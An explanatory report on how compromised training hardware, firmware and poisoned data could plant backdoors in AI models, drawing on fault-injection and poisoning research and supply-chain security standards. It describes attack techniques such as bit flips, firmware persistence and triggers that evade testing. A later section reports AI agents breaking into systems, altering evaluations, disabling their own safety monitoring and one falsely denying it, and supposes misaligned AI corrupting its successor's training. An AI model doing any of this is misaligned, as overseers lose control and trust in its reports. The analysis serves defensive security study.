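# Training-time backdoors in AI models introduced through compromised training hardware

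## How training hardware can alter a model

A neural network uses a fixed procedure to combine its input with a large set of numbers, called weights, and produce an output. During training, processors run examples through the network, measure how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjust each weight slightly, repeating this many thousands of times. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the trained model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. Most published attacks plant the backdoor by tampering with the training examples or by releasing a model that already contains one. Someone who controlled the chips, memory or low-level software of the training machines might instead plant one by altering the weights during training, even if the data, code and starting model were all clean.

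In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) backdoored an image classifier and a filter for harmful text. The classifier labelled a photograph of a cat as a lion when they changed the colours in a ten-by-ten-pixel patch on the cat's foot too slightly for a viewer to notice. The filter, built on the language model BERT, passed a threat to blow up buses and trains as harmless if the word "and" recurred at certain intervals. That spacing never occurs in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing would almost never trigger the backdoor.

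To evaluate such attacks, researchers measure how often the model does what the attacker wants on triggered inputs (the attack success rate) and how much accuracy it loses on clean inputs. Attackers want the accuracy loss to be near zero because people are more likely to inspect a model that has noticeably got worse.

### One training step

Large models train on GPUs, processors that do many multiplications at once, each with its own memory. When a training step begins, that memory holds the current weights and a batch of examples that arrived from storage or over the network. A faulty memory cell can change these numbers, and so can any device with direct access to the memory. NVIDIA's GPUDirect technology, for instance, lets network adapters and storage drives read and write GPU memory directly. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network adapter with its own programmable processor. If its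 firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it, were malicious, it could use this access to change the weights or examples. This danger is inferred from the hardware's design, which is weaker evidence than a working attack.

The GPU then runs the forward pass. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, sums the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. Layer *l* thus computes H_l = f_l(W_l · H_(l−1)). The intermediate values H are the activations, also called feature maps in image networks. A defect in the chip or a deliberate change to it can make the arithmetic circuits produce a wrong product during this step. The GPU also keeps many activations in memory because it will soon need them again, and a bit flip (a stored 0 turning into 1, or the reverse) can change them while they are stored.

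At the last layer, the GPU computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradients, which give the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. This backward pass is exposed to errors in the same circuits and memory as the forward pass, but the location of an error matters more. An error in the derivative at the last layer, where the backward pass starts, can spread to the gradients of every earlier layer, whereas an error in the recorded value of the loss misleads only the people monitoring it.

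In the simplest arrangement for a large run, each of N GPUs holds a copy of the weights and works on its own part of the batch. The GPUs then exchange gradients and all apply the average, g = (g_1 + … + g_N)/N. Network adapters, DPUs and switches carry the gradients, and firmware on these devices could change the values. Transfers carry parity checks or error-correcting codes, as Ma, Pei and colleagues note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). These catch accidental damage, but a device that rewrote a gradient could compute a new code to match. Averaging divides an error in one GPU's gradient by N, but also spreads it to every copy of the model.

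The update is a subtraction: w_new = w_old − ηg, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Common training algorithms also keep running averages of past gradients in memory, so a wrong gradient continues to affect updates for some steps afterward. At intervals, software saves the weights to storage as a checkpoint, from which training can resume and from which the finished model eventually comes. On the way to storage, the weights usually pass through the server's main memory, where the baseboard management controller (BMC) could also reach them. The BMC is a small computer on the server's board that lets operators manage the machine remotely, and according to Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device*, such controllers can access main memory directly. The storage drive's firmware is the last component that could change a weight before it becomes part of the saved model.

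Hardware can make errors of this sort without any attacker. When a chip returns a wrong result and raises no alarm, engineers call it silent data corruption. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts these at 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy server, and trained identical models on both. They made the arithmetic exactly repeatable, so any difference came from the faulty hardware. Within a single step, the error in the gradients was small, reaching about 5% of the size of the true gradients on the worst server. Over many steps, the weights still drifted away from those on the healthy server, while the loss stayed much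 the same. On a few servers, the loss also jumped suddenly during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

Whether a hardware error has a lasting effect on a model depends partly on where it occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits during 1% of the training steps of two small language models. Errors in most of the forward computations made the loss jump sharply, but it recovered in later steps. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much weight each word gives to the others, barely changed the loss at the time but left the largest deviations at the end of training. In a model with about a billion weights, corrupting just ten activations at a time, 813 times, left the final weights 0.69% away from those of a fault-free run. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd,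 Wiesner and Kao, 2026) also reports lasting divergence caused by faults in the GPU's multiplication instructions.

These random errors establish that a wrong number can travel from a circuit to the saved weights unnoticed, which any hardware backdoor requires, but not that someone could steer the result towards a chosen behaviour. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes even the cumulative effect of permanent accidental defects on the final model as largely unexplored.

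### What one flipped bit does to a number

The 32-bit floating-point format gives each number one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for the fraction. If E is the whole number that the exponent bits spell out, the value is

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127).

For 0.1, the exponent field E is 123 and the first factor is about 1.6, since 1.6 × 2^−4 = 0.1. In binary, 123 is 01111011, where the bits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the bit worth 4 from 0 to 1 raises E to 127, which multiplies the number by 16, to 1.6. Flipping the bit worth 128 instead raises E to 251 and turns 0.1 into about 3.4 × 10^37. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the number. If the bit worth 64 is flipped, 0.1 falls to about 5 × 10^−21, which is effectively zero. The other parts of the number matter much less. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.1, and flipping the largest fraction bit gives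 about 0.07.

Xia and colleagues give a general rule for how flipping an exponent bit changes a number. Counting the exponent bits from zero at the lower end, a flip of bit *j* multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. The rule also applies to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, which keeps the eight exponent bits and shortens the fraction. Gradients are mostly tiny numbers with more zeros in the exponent, so flips tend to enlarge them. Xia and colleagues therefore protect training by multiplying the loss by 2^15 before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by 2^15 before the update. The scaling doesn't change the weight update, but between the two steps it keeps the gradients in a range where a flip more often shrinks a number than enlarges it.

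An attacker who only wants to ruin a model can flip the top exponent bit of a weight. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80% with a single flip of that bit in a 16-bit weight. A backdoor requires a smaller change. In *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, Cai, Zhang and Yao observe that most activations lie between −1 and 1, where flipping a sign or fraction bit changes the value too little for the model to learn from. Flipping a bit near the top of the exponent does damage from which training cannot recover, and flipping one near the bottom again changes the value too little. They therefore look for an exponent bit in between that can go from 0 to 1, as in the change from 0.1 to 1.6.

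### Induced faults, trojans and malicious firmware

An attacker may induce faults in sound hardware, build a malicious change into a chip, or install malicious firmware.

Rowhammer is the best-known way of inducing faults. Memory holds each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. Reading a row activates it, and each activation drains a little charge from the cells in neighbouring rows. The memory restores the charge of every row at short intervals (32 milliseconds or less in GDDR6, which is used in many workstation GPUs). A program that activates the same rows often enough within that interval can drain a neighbouring cell until its bit flips. The program needs no special privileges and doesn't need to access the data it changes. But it has to run on the same machine, and the vulnerable cell has to hold part of a number that matters to the model.

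The standard protection is error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that the memory stores alongside the data. On workstation GPUs, one byte of ECC appears to protect every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in that group flips, the memory corrects it. If two flip, the memory detects the error but cannot correct it. If three or more flip, the memory can miscorrect the data and return a wrong value without reporting an error.

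Lin and colleagues (2025) found only eight bit flips in the four sections of GPU memory they attacked with error-correcting code (ECC) off, and turning ECC on stopped the attack. However, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs without ECC, including 387 double flips and two triple flips that ECC could not have repaired. With ECC on, one of the cards had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and in at least one case the corrupted value got through with no error reported. Uncorrectable errors crash the GPU, so most of these flips would be useless to an attacker who wanted to stay hidden. The attack caused no flips on the tested GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in server models such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100.

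ECC protects only against changes to a bit while it is stored in memory. If a circuit computes a wrong product or firmware writes a wrong weight, the memory generates valid check bits for the wrong number, so ECC does not detect these other two kinds of compromise.

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that a modern chip passes through design houses, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, makers of design software and a foundry, and that any of them could insert a trojan. The altered circuit changes the computation only under a rare condition, so the chip passes ordinary tests. In their simulated attack, the trojan was in a chip running an already trained network that read handwritten digits, and it acted only during inference, when the model was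 in use. A trojan meant to shape training would be harder to make work, because the weights change at every step.

An attacker can install malicious firmware without changing the circuit. The baseboard management controller (BMC) has attracted most attention, because it runs independently of the server's operating system and can install firmware updates. InfoQ (2026) reports that an attacker who took over a BMC might keep access even after the owner reinstalled the operating system. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits. The conference slides *LightsOut* describe a 16-megabyte window through which the BMC on one maker's servers can reach main memory. *Penetrating Machine Learning Servers* shows how an attacker can use a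 BMC flaw to gain full control of the host's operating system.

Because GPU memory is separate from main memory, an attacker in the BMC would have to take over the host to reach weights on the GPU, or else alter batches and checkpoints as they pass through main memory. Once the attacker controls the host, the attack looks much like any other intrusion, except that it may survive the clean-up. Firmware is also software, so the attacker can program it to act at a chosen time and on a chosen target, with more precision than Rowhammer allows. A firmware update may remove the malicious code, whereas removing a trojan in the circuit requires replacing the chip.

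### Why a fault during training can last

During inference, the effect of a hardware fault is temporary. Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues point out in *DeepVenom* that reloading the intact weights from disk undoes the damage. The fault also does not carry over to other machines with the model. During training, there is no finished copy to reload. Each step starts from the values in memory, so a fault can affect later steps, and the next checkpoint saves the result.

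A flipped bit in a weight alters the model directly, because the weight is part of the model. A flipped bit in an activation alters it indirectly, through the gradient. For example, if a weight multiplies an activation of 0.1 and the error signal from the later layers is 0.5, the weight's gradient is their product, 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update changes the weight by 0.0005. If a bit flip turns the activation into 1.6 and the error signal stays the same, the gradient is 0.8 and the weight changes by 0.008. The GPU has overwritten the activation by the next batch, but the weight keeps the update, which is sixteen times larger than it would have been. If the same disturbance repeatedly occurs with examples that share a label, the network can learn to associate the disturbance with that label.

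Training can also undo the attacker's changes. In the earlier paper, Cai and colleagues describe training as a self-correcting process in which later passes over the data can repair earlier errors. *DeepVenom* raises the related problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose what they learned before as they learn something new. But the correction acts only through the loss on the training data. If a flipped weight makes the model worse at its task, the resulting gradients push the weight back. An effective backdoor does not change behaviour on clean data, so the loss contains almost nothing to correct. Later updates may still erase the backdoor as a side effect of learning other things. Both papers report backdoors in image models that survived to the end of training, a result that could not have been predicted from the mechanism alone.

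### Hardware among the other points of entry

Clifford and colleagues identified 24 places where someone could insert a backdoor, from the original data to the inputs of the deployed model. The classic method is to poison the training data, but an attacker can also leave the examples unchanged and alter the order in which training presents them, or tamper with the training code, such as the function that computes the loss. These attacks all work by changing the model's weights, as a hardware attack on training would.

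ImpNet acts through the compiler, the program that translates a finished model into instructions for a particular machine. The attack modifies a widely used compiler so that it adds a small detector to the model. When the detector finds the trigger in an input, the compiled model gives the attacker's output instead of its own. The attack succeeded on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on clean ones. Because the weights never change, inspecting them could not reveal the backdoor, and retraining the model does not help if the same compiler processes it afterwards. A backdoor from compromised training hardware would instead lie in the weights, where anyone able to recognise it could find it, and every copy of the model would carry it, even on uncompromised machines.

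In a comment that Schneier (2022) quotes in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*, ImpNet co-author Ross Anderson said that to trust a model, one has to establish where everything in the chain came from, including the software tools and the order of the data. The ImpNet map includes hardware only as the machine on which the finished model will run, and has no separate entry for the machines that train it.

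## The case for treating hardware trust as part of AI safety

Anderson's demand that people trace everything that went into a model repeats an old argument about ordinary software. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made it in his Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Russ Cox's *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) dates the lecture to October 1983 and describes its subject as supply-chain security, a term not yet in common use at the time.

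### A backdoor with no source code

Thompson's attack used a compiler, the program that turns source code into the binary file a computer runs. He changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he added a second one that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled its own source code. Once he had compiled and installed this version, he could delete both changes from the source. Compilers built from the clean source still contained them, and the login program still accepted his password, with "no trace in source anywhere".

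This works because a binary can contain information that its source code no longer states. Thompson's harmless example was the code \v, which stands for a vertical tab. A programmer has to tell the compiler once that \v means character number 11. After that, the source can define \v as \v, because the installed binary already contains the number.

Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack inside his own organisation, according to thaliaarchi's notes, *Trusting Trust*. A colleague in another department discovered it after noticing that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. In the lecture, Thompson warned that he could have used any program that handles other programs, down to microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor. Such changes are harder to detect at lower levels, and he thought a well-installed one in microcode would be "almost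 impossible to detect".

In AI, the training data and code correspond to the source code, the hardware to the compiler, and the weights to the binary. A reviewer could read every example and every line of code without finding a fault, because the fault enters when the hardware turns them into weights. Clements and Lao applied similar reasoning to neural networks in 2018, arguing that protecting only the networks and software was no longer enough because chip companies had outsourced so much of their design and manufacturing that developers could not assume the hardware was trustworthy.

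The parallel is weaker when it comes to carrying out the attack. Thompson's compiler looked for a fixed pattern of text and replaced it with code he had already written. A chip in a training run handles numbers that change at every step, and no one can look up which weights produce a given behaviour. Thompson's success therefore does not show that a chip could insert a backdoor into a model.

The self-copying also has no direct counterpart, because a GPU doesn't build the next GPU the way a compiler compiles the next compiler. Retraining a backdoored model from clean data on clean machines would remove the backdoor, but retraining it on the compromised machines could plant it again.

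In one respect, tampering is harder to detect in models than in compilers. David Wheeler later devised a test for Thompson's attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary. If the suspect binary has not been tampered with, the two files should match bit for bit. The same comparison would not work for models trained on two makes of chip, because the chips usually round numbers and order their sums differently, so even untampered training runs would produce different weights.

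### What the other safeguards assume

On this view, hardware matters to safety because the other safeguards depend on it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes to an AI system. They propose protecting it by securing the infrastructure, auditing the training data and the finished model, and monitoring the model in use. They worry most about poisoned data, but compromised hardware would undermine several of the defences they describe.

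A data audit checks the stored examples, but it cannot establish that the GPU processed those examples or computed the right gradients from them. Code review has the same limit, since a correct instruction to multiply two numbers doesn't guarantee the correct product. Alignment training, the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, also updates the model's weights, usually on the same kind of machine. Compromised hardware could plant a backdoor during that stage or after it.

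A backdoor planted before alignment training might also survive it. In a separate post on AI integrity, Banerjee cites Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models which it fine-tuned to behave badly when a trigger appeared. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. But Anthropic planted those backdoors with training examples written for the purpose, and a backdoor produced by hardware faults might be less robust.

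Banerjee also suggests a check that would work well against poisoned data. If a developer could guarantee that nobody had altered the dataset, it could run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, because the trigger would appear somewhere in the data and set off the backdoor. But an attacker who worked through the hardware might never need to put the trigger in the stored data, so the model could process every example without misbehaving.

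Digital signatures have a similar gap. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each checkpoint so that nobody can swap the weights for a poisoned set. A signature proves that the weights have not changed since someone signed them. If a faulty GPU altered them before signing, the laboratory would sign the altered version.

### Shared suppliers and copied models

Most leading laboratories buy their chips, network equipment and server boards from a small number of companies. An attacker inside one supplier might therefore reach several laboratories without breaking into any of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written with security staff from AI laboratories, tells developers to diversify their suppliers so that none is a single point of failure, and to compensate with other measures for any component where this is not feasible.

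*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), collects precedents from other industries for this kind of access. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades obtained classified information from dozens of countries that used its products. Attackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds used it to reach Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon. Firmware flaws that came to light after a breach at the hardware maker Gigabyte put millions of servers at risk. RAND also lists an allegation of Chinese tampering with computer hardware bound for American companies.

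These cases involved spying or unauthorised access, where the same method can work on many victims. A training backdoor is harder to reuse because laboratories differ in their model designs, number formats and training software. A trojan built into every chip of a certain type would have to recognise a suitable training run and tailor its changes to it, which probably requires inside knowledge of each target. Malicious firmware is more adaptable, since the attacker may be able to update it after delivery. An attacker who compromises a shared supplier therefore gains access to many laboratories at once, but must still do much of the work separately for each model.

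If the attack worked, the damage could spread widely, because every copy of the model would carry the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant in 2028 that adds subtle security flaws when it recognises American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies deploy the code for nine months before anyone discovers the backdoor, and then have to rewrite much of it because they cannot tell which parts are safe. The attackers in this scenario poison public code, but the damage would be the same if they had compromised the training hardware instead.

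Banerjee himself doubts that such a backdoor would go unnoticed. A trigger that covers all American software would be so common that testers would probably set it off before release. An obscure phrase would be easier to hide but would affect only the software that contained it, unless the attacker could insert the phrase elsewhere. He also suggests that AI agents built on the same model might be able to pass a trigger to each other in ordinary messages, though he says he has not fully tested this.

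### Why tests and inspection may miss it

Developers decide whether a model is safe to release largely by testing its behaviour. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/*n* of inputs of that kind. After a million tests without a failure, the bound is about three in a million. This is useful evidence about accidental failures, which arise on ordinary inputs, but not about backdoors, because the attacker chooses an input that the tests are unlikely to include.

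If the trigger is a string of eight random lower-case letters, there are 26^8, or about 209 billion, possibilities. A tester who put a different random string into each of a million prompts would have about a one in 209,000 chance of hitting the trigger, and would first have to know that it was an eight-letter string. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that is even harder to find because it needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company that never appears in the laboratory's tests.

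Developers can also check the model's weights or activations for suspicious patterns, but the tools for doing so run on GPUs too. A compromised GPU could in principle return normal-looking values to the tool, much as Thompson's compiler produced a backdoored program from clean source. This would be difficult, since the hardware would have to detect the inspection and fake consistent results. Inspectors could also copy the weights to another supplier's machines and check them there, which costs far less than retraining the model.

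Protection against theft makes that copying harder. Thiergart and colleagues want the most sensitive models to stay in "weight enclaves", isolated systems in a single building with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Training, fine-tuning and research into the model's internal workings would all take place there. A full set of weights would have to be carried to another enclave on encrypted storage media. A laboratory could equip one enclave with different hardware for checking models, but if it bought the same chips for every enclave, its evidence of safety would depend on the same supplier it was trying to check.

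### AI systems as the attacker

Banerjee and Aarne list four main threats to integrity: states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents, which are systems with goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might interfere with its successor's training so that the new model shared its goals. It might well have the opportunity, because AI companies already use models to write code and intend to automate much of their research. Banerjee adds that a model with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve whoever planted it, could pass that loyalty on in the same way. This would restore something like the self-copying in Thompson's attack, with each model helping to corrupt the next.

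Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models probably lacked the ability to do this. Events at OpenAI in July 2026 weaken that judgement, at least about access. Agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. On July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI later described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring and one agent falsely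 denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

The agents gained access through software, and no hardware was compromised. They also did not set out to shape a successor. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation calculated its scores. The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI agents can reach systems their developers meant to keep from them, including some used for research, but they are not evidence that agents have tampered with another model's weights.

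An agent with that much access could alter the training data or code directly, so it would have little need for a hardware attack. Firmware might still be useful to it for hiding code, which can survive there even if the operating system is reinstalled. An agent might be able to do this because full control of a server sometimes includes the ability to install new firmware, whereas changing a chip's circuit would require access to its design or manufacture.

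Thiergart and colleagues also treat misaligned models as a kind of insider threat. They wrote their standard mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research, where a model would have the most access to the machines that train the next one. Their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, but they expect the defences against hostile states to provide much of the same protection.

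### Governments that distrust chips

Governments already treat foreign chips as a possible means of attack. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The United States had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. It cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that NVIDIA could track its chips and shut them down remotely. *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (heise online) quotes the regulator's claim that the company's chips had "serious security issues".

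NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued against adding such features, because hackers could exploit any secret control built into a chip. It gave the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the project damaged trust in the systems it was supposed to protect.

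The Chinese regulator had some reason to raise the subject, because in May 2025 two members of the US Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to carry mechanisms for detecting smuggling or misuse. The regulator's statement referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. China is also under suspicion, and RAND's list of supply-chain threats includes alleged Chinese efforts to use Huawei and ZTE equipment against American targets. Clements and Lao had already suggested that a government might press a chip designer or foundry to alter products bound for other countries.

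In the H20 dispute, "backdoor" meant remote tracking and shutdown. Neither side mentioned hidden behaviour in models trained on the chips, so the dispute is not evidence that anyone has attempted a training backdoor. It does show that suspicions about chips are hard to settle, because the regulator relied on unnamed experts, NVIDIA relied on its own assurance, and a buyer has no simple way to confirm that a chip does only what its maker describes.

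### What security standards ask of hardware suppliers

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* has become a common reference for how well laboratories should protect their models. It sets out five security levels, each with sample measures. Hardware requirements become much stricter at the upper levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main requirements for hardware and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
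| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with a built-in basis for verifying software and blocking malicious code |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | A review of suppliers' security; tracking of all network devices |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Devices only from reviewed suppliers, avoiding any accused of espionage |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A source-code audit of all hardware |
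| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware made in-house or by continuously vetted suppliers; formal verification of key components |

RAND describes GPUs and network cards, which compute the gradients and carry them between machines, as "a particularly large gap" in hardware auditing at SL4. No one could achieve SL5 when RAND published the report, and RAND expected that laboratories would need help from national security agencies to do so.

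RAND designed these levels to prevent the theft of weights and left tampering outside its scope. Some of the measures, such as choosing suppliers carefully, would help with both. But a limit on how much data can leave a building makes a model hard to steal and does not stop a chip from changing the weights in place. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, applies at SL5 to components critical for keeping the weights secret. RAND's example is the interface between the protected system and the outside world, which a laboratory could verify without checking the circuits that do the training.

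Banerjee argues that no framework of similar standing covers integrity. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national programme that would extend SL5 to cover malicious modification and sabotage. The proposal lists hardware security as the first need. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem, although AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property.

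Thiergart and colleagues' draft goes furthest towards filling the gap. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Laboratories would pass their security requirements down through layers of subcontractors and inspect critical components with X-rays and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, they would test a sample to check that the chips keep the host computer out of their protected memory, produce valid attestations (signed reports of the firmware and software they are running) and reject unsigned firmware.

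A chip could pass that trial and still contain a trojan that activates only under a rare condition. The draft acknowledges that someone who alters a chip during manufacture could "bypass all other security mechanisms", so it asks chip makers to guard against tampering from the design stage onward. Existing products don't meet its requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code verification depend on a secure area in the server's main processor. A laboratory that wants the GPU to control these functions itself has to persuade the supplier while the chip is being designed, years before delivery.

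## The case for putting poisoned data and insiders first

These hardware defences will take years to arrive, and until then an attacker can do a lot of harm without touching a chip. The simplest method is to put harmful text where the developer will collect it as training data. Training on that text changes the necessary weights automatically, whereas an attacker tampering with hardware has to work out which weights to change, which is the hardest part of that attack. Banerjee and Aarne therefore treat poisoned data as the main threat to AI integrity and pay very little attention to hardware.

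### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion is the more serious worry because ordinary performance tests tend to expose sabotage.

The mildest form of subversion is a consistent political bias, which evaluators can find by asking many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find, and attackers can already plant one. The most serious form is a fully developed secret loyalty. A model with such a loyalty would need no trigger, because it would pursue the attacker's interests across many situations and hide that it was doing so. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models were not yet capable enough for this but might be soon.

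Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of new conversations of that kind, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user lacked such views or the politician was different. Auditors who did not already know which politician to ask about tried five ways of questioning the models and found nothing.

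The training set contained about 60,000 conversations, whereas an ordinary backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after about 900 examples. Complicated behaviour seems to take far more training, which favours attackers who poison data, because they can have other AI models write the conversations, as Lamerton and Roger did. An attacker who corrupts the arithmetic would have to convey the same behaviour by changing numbers. But more poisoned data also gives defenders more to find. When an eighth of a dataset was poisoned, a monitoring model gave its highest rating for concern to seven of the 100 conversations it read, and five of those seven were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, it gave that rating to three conversations, one of which was poisoned.

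### The attackers and their routes

Banerjee and Aarne put states first on their list of likely attackers because states have money, knowledge of undisclosed software flaws and a record of sabotaging other technologies. Insiders, who come next, already have access and know where monitoring is weak, though they risk prosecution. Executives need particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls. Terrorist groups might try too, but would probably have to settle for crude poisoning of public data. The list also includes misaligned AI agents but leaves out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from theft or ransom.

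The experts RAND interviewed about the theft of model weights also agreed that insiders were a major risk, but their opinions on supply-chain attacks varied widely.

In their section on attack vectors, Banerjee and Aarne name two main routes. One is to poison the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which relies heavily on public text. The other is to poison the smaller, mostly private datasets for post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. The section doesn't mention chips, firmware or memory. They give lower priority to other attacks, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise to them, because they consider these relatively easy to detect. They make an exception for an attacker who swaps the whole model for a poisoned one. They exclude bugs that slow down training, although they find such attacks "quite plausible".

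They mention hardware only briefly elsewhere in their report. They list supply-chain compromise as one way a state could gain access, and they would like a hardware-enforced channel for checking the weights of a model in use. They also suggest making training runs exactly repeatable so that auditors could check them.

Banerjee and Aarne's reason for ranking weight changes low does not apply to a hardware backdoor. Zeroed weights and random noise damage the model, so the loss jumps and developers notice, but a successful backdoor barely changes the loss on clean data. They therefore offer no argument that hardware tampering would be easy to detect, and the case for ranking it lower depends on how much easier the other routes are.

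### What it takes to poison a model

Poisoning public data can be very cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the public dataset's approximately 400 million captioned images.

The best-known evidence on language models comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, so the larger ones trained on more text. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training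 text. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as noticeable damage, and the trigger caused an increase of more than 200. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest models'. Earlier work had assumed that attackers needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

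A backdoor that produces gibberish has limited use for an attacker, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive post-training. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the models issue a command to download and run the attacker's program whenever they saw a file path containing the word "anthropic". With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced this command in about half of its attempts. Given 32 attempts at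 each prompt, it did so at least once on 92.7% of prompts. That figure fell to 10.5% when the trigger was instead a rare string of characters planted in the input. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command.

The 0.1% dose works out to about 500,000 documents, and much smaller doses had little effect. In the runs by Hu and colleagues, 250 documents produced no successes at any model size, and 2,500 produced a 1.4% success rate in a single run of the largest model. Their documents were only about 200 tokens each, so those 2,500 contained roughly as much text as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple backdoor in a model fresh from pretraining, and a useful backdoor in a finished agent may take far more.

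An outsider could publish half a million short documents. Banerjee describes a Russian network of about 150 websites that has published millions of articles designed for AI companies' web crawlers. But he found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. An outsider also cannot control which documents a developer selects.

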